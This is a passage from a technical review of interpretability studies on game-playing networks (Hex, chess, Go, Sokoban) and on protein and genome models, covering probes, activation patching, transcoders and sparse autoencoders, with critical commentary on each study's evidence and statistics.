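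For each behavioural test, the researchers built 100 boards on which the program would win only if it used the concept correctly. They also measured how much better each probe did on real boards than on boards whose cells they had scrambled in a consistent way. The scrambled boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. By the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces, and probes could read most of them well.

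This control can also give a concept a misleadingly low score. Two concepts about forcing sequences along the edge of the board scored low because probes could detect them almost as easily on the scrambled boards. These patterns can occur in only a few places, so a probe can learn them all.

The program did worse with "dead cells", empty cells that can no longer affect the outcome. Filling one wastes a move, but at the end of training the program still did so in 25% of the tests. Probes also detected this concept less well than most others, so in this case a low probe score did correspond to a gap in behaviour. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program may be indifferent to a wasted move when it doesn't change who wins, so a concept that matters to people may do little to help the network win.

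The program's behaviour also improved before probe accuracy did. The search seems to have discovered the concepts first, and the network then learned them by training to match the search's choices. For a while, probes of the network did not show everything the whole program could do, so an auditor of such a system would have to examine the search as well. The study did not test whether changing a concept's representation changes play, so the match between probes and behaviour does not prove that the representations cause the behaviour.

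### Finding concepts without names

All the probes above test for concepts that people listed in advance. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts missing from such lists. They assumed that there is a reason when AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.

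They started with positions in which the final version of AlphaZero preferred a different move from a slightly weaker version of itself. Whatever explained the difference was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they took the line that the search chose and several lines that it rejected, leaving out rejected lines that were nearly as good. They then looked for a vector $v$ that solved

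$$\min_v \sum_i |v_i| \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^{+}_t \;\ge\; v\cdot z^{-}_{t,j}\ \text{ for all } t, j$$

Here $z^{+}_t$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z^{-}_{t,j}$ is the list after $t$ moves of a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. If the concept is "active pieces", the chosen line should score higher for it than the rejected ones at every step. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality reverses. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions trivially, so a working version also needs a minimum gap or fixed scale.

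This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values again tends to produce a vector with few non-zero entries.

The conditions have a weakness, though, because a vector that only measured how good a position is for AlphaZero would also separate chosen lines from rejected ones, whatever the reason for the choice. When the researchers tried the method on known strategic themes, the conditions held in 92% of new cases near the end of the network, but that result does not rule out such a general vector. Better evidence comes from an intervention, in which pushing the activations towards a theme's vector could help the network solve more puzzles on that theme. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the study, includes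 this test, but only for known themes, not the newly discovered concepts.

### Two filters

The method produced many candidates, some of which were known concepts or applied only to a single position. Schut and colleagues first kept only those they could teach to another network. For each candidate, they collected "prototypes", positions in which its vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

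Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on prototypes brought them to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. From each set of activations, they calculated the main directions in which the activations varied. They then compared how well the two sets of directions could reconstruct the concept vector:

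$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u^{\text{human}}_i\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u^{\text{AZ}}_i\Big\rVert^2$$

A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ that they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

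Here, "novel" means that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The filter doesn't measure whether people understand the pattern, and a grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tested whether four of the world's strongest chess players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, could learn the concepts. Each player was given three or four concepts that no other player received, and first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. The players then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers asked the players to spend two hours on each test and one hour studying.

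| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Over 13 concepts, that average is a total gain of 11 puzzles, and whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but much less clearly.

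A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the network students were compared with training on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned from AlphaZero's solutions that it often plays quiet, unnatural-looking moves, and then looked for such moves in the next test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players of this strength are less susceptible to it. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random, with only four per concept in each set. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to separate these explanations.

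The study also provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the players saw only concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Those that failed presumably include known concepts and meaningless vectors, but may also include concepts AlphaZero uses that can't be taught from a few examples. Nobody knows how many belong in each group. The method also misses any concept that doesn't correspond to a single linear direction. The concepts it filters out or misses could be the ones that should worry an auditor most.

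The concepts the players learned are also hard to put into words. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn to continue an attack on the king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any label oversimplifies it. Another concept involves provoking a small weakness near the enemy king, which later makes it possible to give up the queen for a long-term advantage. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. Yet the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the concept's examples have in common.

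The researchers tried to clarify the concepts by linking them to known ones that tend to appear in the same positions. But in the 2023 version of the paper, the resulting network contained 29% of all possible links, so a link doesn't narrow down a concept's meaning very much. The players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which is a form of understanding, but an auditor needs a description of a concept to tell where it stops applying or whether AlphaZero uses it wrongly.

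Some of AlphaZero's strange moves may not involve an alien concept. In one drawn endgame, it chose a pawn move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called the move wrong in practice, because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to err. AlphaZero's training assumes a strong opponent and gives it no reason to prefer one draw to another. The wasted moves in Hex may have a similar cause.

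### Unfamiliar openings

A concept probe is more useful to an auditor if it also works in unusual situations. Chess960 can test this, because it has almost the same rules as chess but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search, but plays Chess960 much less well.

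The researchers chose six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (safe squares for a knight deep in the opponent's territory). They took labelled positions for standard chess from an existing set of puzzles. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers then trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. One used sparse vectors like those of Schut's team, one was an ordinary logistic probe, and the third was a small neural network. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

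Probes using the sparse vectors were around 80–85% accurate for well-defined concepts in layers 2 to 5. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% for all three kinds of probe. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations" in the layers that matter most for play. That is possible, but the drop in accuracy does not show that new concepts replaced the old ones. As with piece imbalance in AlphaZero, the later layers may no longer use the old concepts or may store them in another form. The study also reports no scores for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the early accuracy came from the board input rather than from what the network had learned.

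The researchers then trained probes on standard positions and tested them on Chess960. The table gives the accuracy of two of the three kinds of probe.

| Concept | Sparse vector: standard | Sparse vector: Chess960 | Logistic: standard | Logistic: Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
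| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Accuracy fell for every concept with all three kinds of probe. The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, but the individual drops range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points and average 8 for the sparse vectors. With only 40 Chess960 positions per concept, any single figure could be off by several points, though the direction is consistent.

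Lomasov's team conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts, and its weaker play in Chess960 is consistent with that. But the probes had also trained only on standard positions, so they may have learned to recognise features that accompany a concept in standard chess but not in Chess960. The network's own representation of the concept could then be intact. Training the probes on Chess960 positions instead might have shown which explanation was right. Logistic probes trained this way were usually even less accurate, falling to 59% for knight outposts, but they had far fewer examples to learn from, which could explain the result without any fault in the network.

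## Tracing how game-playing networks choose a move

Probes showed that AlphaZero's network represents many concepts that chess players use, but they did not show how it gets from those concepts to a move. To find out, researchers have to follow information through a network and change it along the way. Games suit this work because a program can list the legal moves and, in many positions, identify the best one.

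### Ladders in Go

In 2023, interpretability researchers looked for one tactic, the ladder, in Leela Zero, an open-source Go network with 47 million parameters. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group of stones diagonally across the board and captures them at the edge. The chase fails if the defender already has a stone in its path. On 50 pairs of boards, the network typically gave the chasing move a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when a stone blocked it.

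The team then pasted activations from the blocked board into the network's run on the clear one, a method called activation patching. The network has 256 channels, each a grid with one activation for every point on the board. Pasting a single channel from the blocked board into the first five layers produced 80% of the blocking stone's full effect. The next most important channel produced 16%.

The network therefore recorded in one early channel whether the ladder worked. The team could explain much less of what came before and after that channel. The 154 components the team identified as its inputs accounted for only about 40% of its effect, and later layers spread the signal so widely that the team did not try to map the whole circuit. The network also handles ladders separately in each of four directions, and the team studied only one. Explaining one tactic leaves out the rest of the network's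 play, including any weaknesses like those opponents have exploited in other Go programs.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's design. Its newer networks are transformers that keep a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each token of text. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores in a single square's activations.

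Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether one of these networks computes future moves or only recognises familiar patterns. They ran the network without search and chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect the score of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

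To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that simple pattern recognition was unlikely to explain the difference. They then copied activations from the altered board into the network's run on the original board, one square at a time. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands (counting both players' moves) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's target.

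The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the right first move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the researchers blocked the relevant heads from carrying information out of the third move's target square, these log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

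The attention head also suggested a design for a probe. Let $t_1$ be the square where the first move lands and $h_s$ the activations on square $s$. Apart from a constant, the probe gives each square $y$ the score

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^\top M\, h_{t_1}$$

where training adjusts the matrix $M$ so that the third move's target gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form identifies the square that the piece comes from. The probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

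The 92% figure applies to difficult puzzles that the network solves, not to ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also say they have no precise description of the algorithm. They followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

### Replacing the layers of a chess network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to analyze a whole network instead of one mechanism. They studied BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Each of its 15 layers has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a fully connected part, which processes each square separately. The researchers trained a sparse replacement to imitate each part. The replacements for the fully connected parts are called transcoders, and those for the attention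 parts are similar. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any given square.

An attention feature has the following activation on square $i$:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations on square $j$, $w$ determines what kind of information the feature reads there, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$. Each term in the sum belongs to one square, so researchers can see, for example, that a feature is active on h7 because of a bishop on d3.

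Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features scored 4.15 on average, attention features 3.73 and the network's original neurons only 2.05. Training only on chess had evidently not given each neuron a clear meaning. The higher scores came from the method used to extract the features, which researchers also use on general models.

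The researchers selected 21 features and wrote a rule for each that a program could check. Precision is the share of a feature's activations for which its rule holds, and recall is the share of the rule's cases in which the feature is active.

| What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
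| The target square of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square that an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

High precision with low recall means the label is true but too broad. Half the board matches the colour of the king's square, but the feature in the last row is active on only 8.6% of those squares, and the label doesn't specify which ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network often makes finer distinctions than their rules do.

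The 21 features were also hand-picked from about 490,000, so the table cannot show what share of the network people could label. Lin and colleagues report that language models still struggle to label these features reliably, which leaves much of the work to people who know chess.

### A missed checkmate

BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 puzzles that require checkmate in one move. Lin and colleagues examined one that it failed to solve. White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, where the bishop on d3 protects her. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

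For each of these moves, the researchers removed each active feature in turn and measured how the move's probability changed. They kept the 200 features with the largest effects and linked those that affected one another. The diagram for the checkmate included three attention features that carry information about the bishop from square d3 to square h7. Cutting those connections lowered the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. This larger drop is weaker evidence of what the features normally do, because subtracting twice the contribution reverses it instead of removing it.

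Another feature marks squares that Black's rook on f7 defends. It was active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook's path, but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of checkmate fell to 9.3%. We would expect this drop if the network uses the feature to check for defenders.

The third finding is that removing White's own pawn on g2 from the board nearly fixed the mistake, even though the pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing a first-layer feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect.

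| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalues defence. They argue that the pawn protects the queen on h3 and shields the king, which makes a quick attack seem less urgent. The table strongly supports the claim that the pawn matters, but not this explanation. The first-layer feature just detects the pawn, so removing it is much like taking the pawn off the board.

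The interventions on later steps had small effects. Reversing a feature that tracks whether the queen is protected raised the probability of checkmate by 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62 points. Copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%. Most of the path from the pawn to the mistake remains unexplained.

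The replacements also leave out part of the computation. Each one explains more than 60% of the variation in the output of the part it replaces, so up to 40% could be missing where the fit is worst. Attention in the middle layers is among the harder parts to reproduce. These figures are for each replacement on its own, and errors could build up if all 30 ran in sequence. The diagrams are even more selective, keeping 200 of the 57,600 active features in a position (30 on each of 64 squares in each of 30 replacements).

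An explanation of one move may not help much with another. When the network's two most likely moves in a position were compared, the 100 most influential features for each overlapped by an average of 7%. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2%.

### Right answers that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that their network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied puzzles that a network of the same design got wrong. They adapted the logit lens to read the network's provisional move after each layer. In a tournament, these moves reached an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 993 after layer 5, 1,670 after the next-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

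In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer but ended up choosing another. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones selected by similar criteria. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87%, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68%.

To check whether a middle layer had picked the right move by luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests. Again, the third move's target square had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single attention connection that Jenner's team had found lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

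The network was still looking ahead in these positions, but its choice of move did not always depend on this connection. In some puzzles, patching detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the connection removed the right move from first place in 30% of these puzzles. In the rest, something else in the network must have supported the move.

To find out what overrode the solution, the researchers measured which properties of a position each layer's choices favoured. They used Stockfish's formulas for properties such as the safety of the king. For a property $c$, they calculated

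$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured cautious ones.

The researchers then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering after the next-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

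This is good evidence that a preference for caution contributes to the mistakes. But steering may have done more than recover answers the network had already found, because the steered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often require bold moves, so a bolder network will solve more of them even when it hadn't already found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues also don't know in detail how the network implements the preference.

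Leela's networks learn to predict how often a search visits each move. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93% of the visits on average, so the training objective did not favor caution in these positions. The researchers suggest that caution is usually sensible in normal games and that the network also applies it to rare positions where it is wrong.

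Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the algorithm determines the output. Someone who had read only the evidence for look-ahead might have expected the network to play these checkmates. An auditor would also need to trace the competing influences through to the last layer, where much of the override happens. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the network lacks the ability to find the right one. Both problems arose even though the network was trained on a single game.

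### Different components at different skill levels

The parts of a network that matter can change without any change to its weights. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a family of networks that predict the moves players of different strengths will make. One input is the player's Elo rating, so researchers can change the skill level a network imitates without retraining it.

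Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, disabled each of the 128 attention heads in a Maia-3 network, one at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500. He measured the effect on moves such as knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. He then calculated the average depth of the heads, weighted by the size of their effects:

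$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, E_\ell}{\sum_\ell E_\ell}$$

where $E_\ell$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $\ell$.

For knight forks, $D$ rose by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it rose by 0.52 to 0.55. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads contributed much more as the rating rose and accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at a rating of 2500. Blunders also came to depend on deeper heads, even as the network became less likely to choose them, so greater confidence in good moves can't explain the whole change. An auditor who mapped the circuit for forks at a low rating would have missed much of what drives the network's choice at a high one.

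### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Researchers have explained more of how a network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move would do.

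Researchers trained small probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The probes worked much better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Together, the predictions formed a map of arrows, often with connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes dropped a path that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also change the agent's behaviour by editing these plans.

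Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan of a similar network without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. A high activation at a square in one of the "right" channels means a box on that square will move right. The researchers classified 59 channels as holding parts of paths, gave 16 others different labels, and could not label the remaining 21.

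Researchers tested the division of the network's channels into 59 path channels and 37 others by erasing what the channels remembered from the previous step. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the others. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

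The network applies the same small grid of weights at every square, so Taufeeque and colleagues could also see how it builds a plan. Some weights extend a path forward by one square, and others extend it backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative activations, and the same weights carry these back along the path, erasing it. When there are two competing routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

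This explanation led to a useful prediction. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and longer paths tended to fade. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. The prediction came from the weights, so it didn't depend on explaining one position at a time, which was how Lin's team worked.

Reading the channels directly also gave better control of the agent than using probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for probe-based edits. The researchers found that the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They still describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered.

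### How much the architecture and the rules help

All these networks have a layout that matches the board. Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT were trained just as narrowly, but they receive lists of moves and have no such layout. Researchers had to find a representation of the board in their activations before they could study how the networks used it. Narrow training alone therefore doesn't provide this advantage, but developers can more easily match a network's layout to its subject when the network has only one subject.

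Monroe and colleagues say this match is much of the reason Maia-3 is easy to analyse. Their design, Chessformer, uses one token per square and scores each move from its starting and target squares. Its attention has separate terms for the content of squares and their geometric relationship. For a given square, the geometric term had an average correlation of 0.77 between positions, compared with 0.23 for the content term. Researchers can therefore study much of how the network represents piece movement separately from how it responds to a particular position.

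Monroe and colleagues also trained a transcoder on Maia-3 and found many features for tactics such as forks and pins. Some features made little sense until they looked at which squares activated them. But they call these results preliminary, and their controlled comparisons between designs measured playing strength and prediction, not interpretability.

Even when a network's layout matches the board, the activations on a square may not describe that square. In Leela Zero, activations along the top edge of the board hold information about whether to pass, and checkerboard patterns across the board hold the estimate of who will win.

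Exact rules also helped, because they let researchers make small, legal changes to a board, check features automatically and identify the right move. Without known solutions, Sandmann and colleagues couldn't have recognised that a middle layer's move was right and the network's final answer was wrong. This advantage comes from the task, so researchers could also use chess puzzles to study a general model.

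Taufeeque and colleagues believe that their description of the Sokoban network is the most detailed of any network of its complexity. They say that explanations of language models cover simpler algorithms or apply only to particular prompts. This comparison favours the Sokoban network, but that network is also far smaller than the language models, has a layout that matches its board, and plays a game with exact rules. The comparison therefore cannot show how much narrow training contributed to making the network easier to explain.

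## Case studies of protein and genome models

Chess engines gave researchers labels for almost any position, but no program can work out everything that each part of a protein does. Researchers studying protein models can instead use public databases, where biologists have recorded decades of experimental results. If a good expert vocabulary makes specialist models easier to interpret, protein models should be easier to interpret too.

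### What the models learn and where the labels come from

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid. Biologists call each position in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

A protein language model learns from sequences alone. The developers of ESM-2, a widely used family of such models, hid about 15% of the residues in each sequence and trained the model to predict them from the rest. Training minimises

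$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid when it sees only the visible ones. The data include no descriptions of what proteins do. But evolution tends to preserve the residues that a protein needs, such as those that hold a zinc ion in place, so recognising a zinc-binding site helps a model fill in the gaps. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, trained a newer model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences with the same kind of objective. Its largest version has 6 billion parameters.

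The labels come from existing biological databases. Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that human curators have reviewed, marks which residues bind a metal, form the active site of an enzyme, or belong to a domain (a section of the chain that folds as a unit). InterPro combines several databases of protein families and domains. The Gene Ontology is a standard list of terms for what genes and proteins do, linked by relations such as "is a" and "part of". For DNA, catalogues of binding motifs list the short sequences to which proteins attach when they switch genes on or off. Nobody has labelled the function of each phrase in ordinary web text this thoroughly.

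### Matching a feature to a label

Suppose a feature is active on 50 residues, and 40 of them lie inside an annotated binding site of 80 residues. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40/80, or 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

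Researchers calculate this score for every pair of feature and label and accept the pairs above a cutoff. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) set the cutoff at 0.5 and required a pair to pass it on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

Simon and Zou also changed the definition of recall, so that a domain counts as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it. One feature fires on only two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. Counting individual residues, its precision is perfect but its recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. The new definition raises both its recall and its F1 to 1. It would also raise the F1 of the feature in the first example from 0.62 to 0.89.

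The change is reasonable, because a detector for two important residues shouldn't count as a failed detector for a whole domain. But a perfect score no longer means that the label describes the feature well. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain", for example, doesn't specify which two residues matter or why. A label can also be too narrow. Three features in one cluster matched a barrel-shaped domain found in certain bacterial receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to those receptors, while the other two passed the cutoff even though they responded to barrel-shaped proteins more generally.

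### Neurons and dictionary entries

Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, six layers and 320 activations per residue in each layer. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 entries on each layer and used 433 Swiss-Prot concepts to compare its entries with the original neurons. As a control, they shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

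| | Units per layer | Units with a match | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Dictionary entries | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Dictionary entries, shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

In the control, dictionaries for the shuffled model still had hundreds of entries for individual amino acids, which anyone could read from the input, but none for the more complex concepts. The matches to complex concepts therefore depend on what the model learned.

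The dictionary has 32 times as many units, so the increase from 46 matches to 2,548 raises the share of units with a match only from 14% to 25%. The 25% is the best case, since Simon and Zou say elsewhere that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features across layers. The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is more impressive.

This is weaker evidence that the model stores concepts in superposition than Simon and Zou think. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the transformer's residual stream, the running total of its layers' outputs. The architecture doesn't favor any particular axes for this total, so a coordinate could mix several concepts even if the concepts' directions didn't overlap. A layer with 320 dimensions also has room for 143 concepts without overlap. The thousands of matched dictionary entries do suggest superposition, but a dictionary can split one concept across many entries.

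Like training on chess alone, training on proteins alone did not give individual neurons clear meanings. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes similar work that expanded 480 neurons, each encoding multiple features, into 20,000 units.

### Models that predict structure

Boltz-2 predicts the structure of complexes, such as a drug molecule attached to its target, and estimates how tightly the parts bind. It divides a complex into tokens, which are residues or pieces of the drug molecule. It keeps one list of activations for each token and another for every pair of tokens. A complex with 300 tokens has 90,000 pairs, far too many for researchers to describe one by one.

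Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, compressed the table of pairs into a short summary for each token. They then trained one dictionary to rebuild both kinds of activation. For tokens $i$ and $j$, the rebuilt pair activations are

$$\hat z_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} f_i + D^{\text{col}} f_j + b$$

where $f_i$ lists the active entries for token $i$.

This formula adds a contribution from each token, so it cannot represent which residues are paired with each other. Suppose residue 1 bonds with residue 2, and residue 3 with residue 4. The activation for "bonded" should be 1 for these two pairs and 0 for the pairs (1, 4) and (3, 2). But any sum of this form has $\hat z_{12} + \hat z_{34} = \hat z_{14} + \hat z_{32}$, which would require 2 to equal 0. An entry can mark a residue as part of a disulfide bond, and one did so with an F1 of 0.79, but the dictionary cannot reconstruct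 which residue is at the other end. This is a significant omission because the model is meant to predict which parts touch.

For 24–29% of the annotated concepts, depending on the layer, at least one entry had an F1 of 0.5 or more. Counting recall per complex instance instead of per token raised this to 50–53%. The corresponding figures for neurons in the last layer of a larger ESM-2 model were 0.8% and 19.7%. Because the model, the tool and the number of candidates all differ, the comparison can't show how much the dictionary helped. The percentages also measure how much of the catalogue the dictionary covers, not the share of the dictionary's 16,384 entries that have a label.

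The researchers then used the dictionary to predict Boltz-2's own estimates of binding strength. A simple formula with 291 entries explained about 53% of the variation in those estimates. At each layer, most of the ten entries that influenced the prediction most were active on the small molecule. Migliorini and colleagues could not name those entries because few annotations exist for small molecules.

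### Genomes and cells

Evo 2 is a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on genomes from across all forms of life. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) reports features in the model that correspond to the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, to binding motifs, and to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The prophage feature also responded to spacers in CRISPR arrays, which are short pieces of DNA that bacteria have copied from viruses. Those responses make biological sense, but they would count as errors if the feature were checked against a catalogue of prophages.

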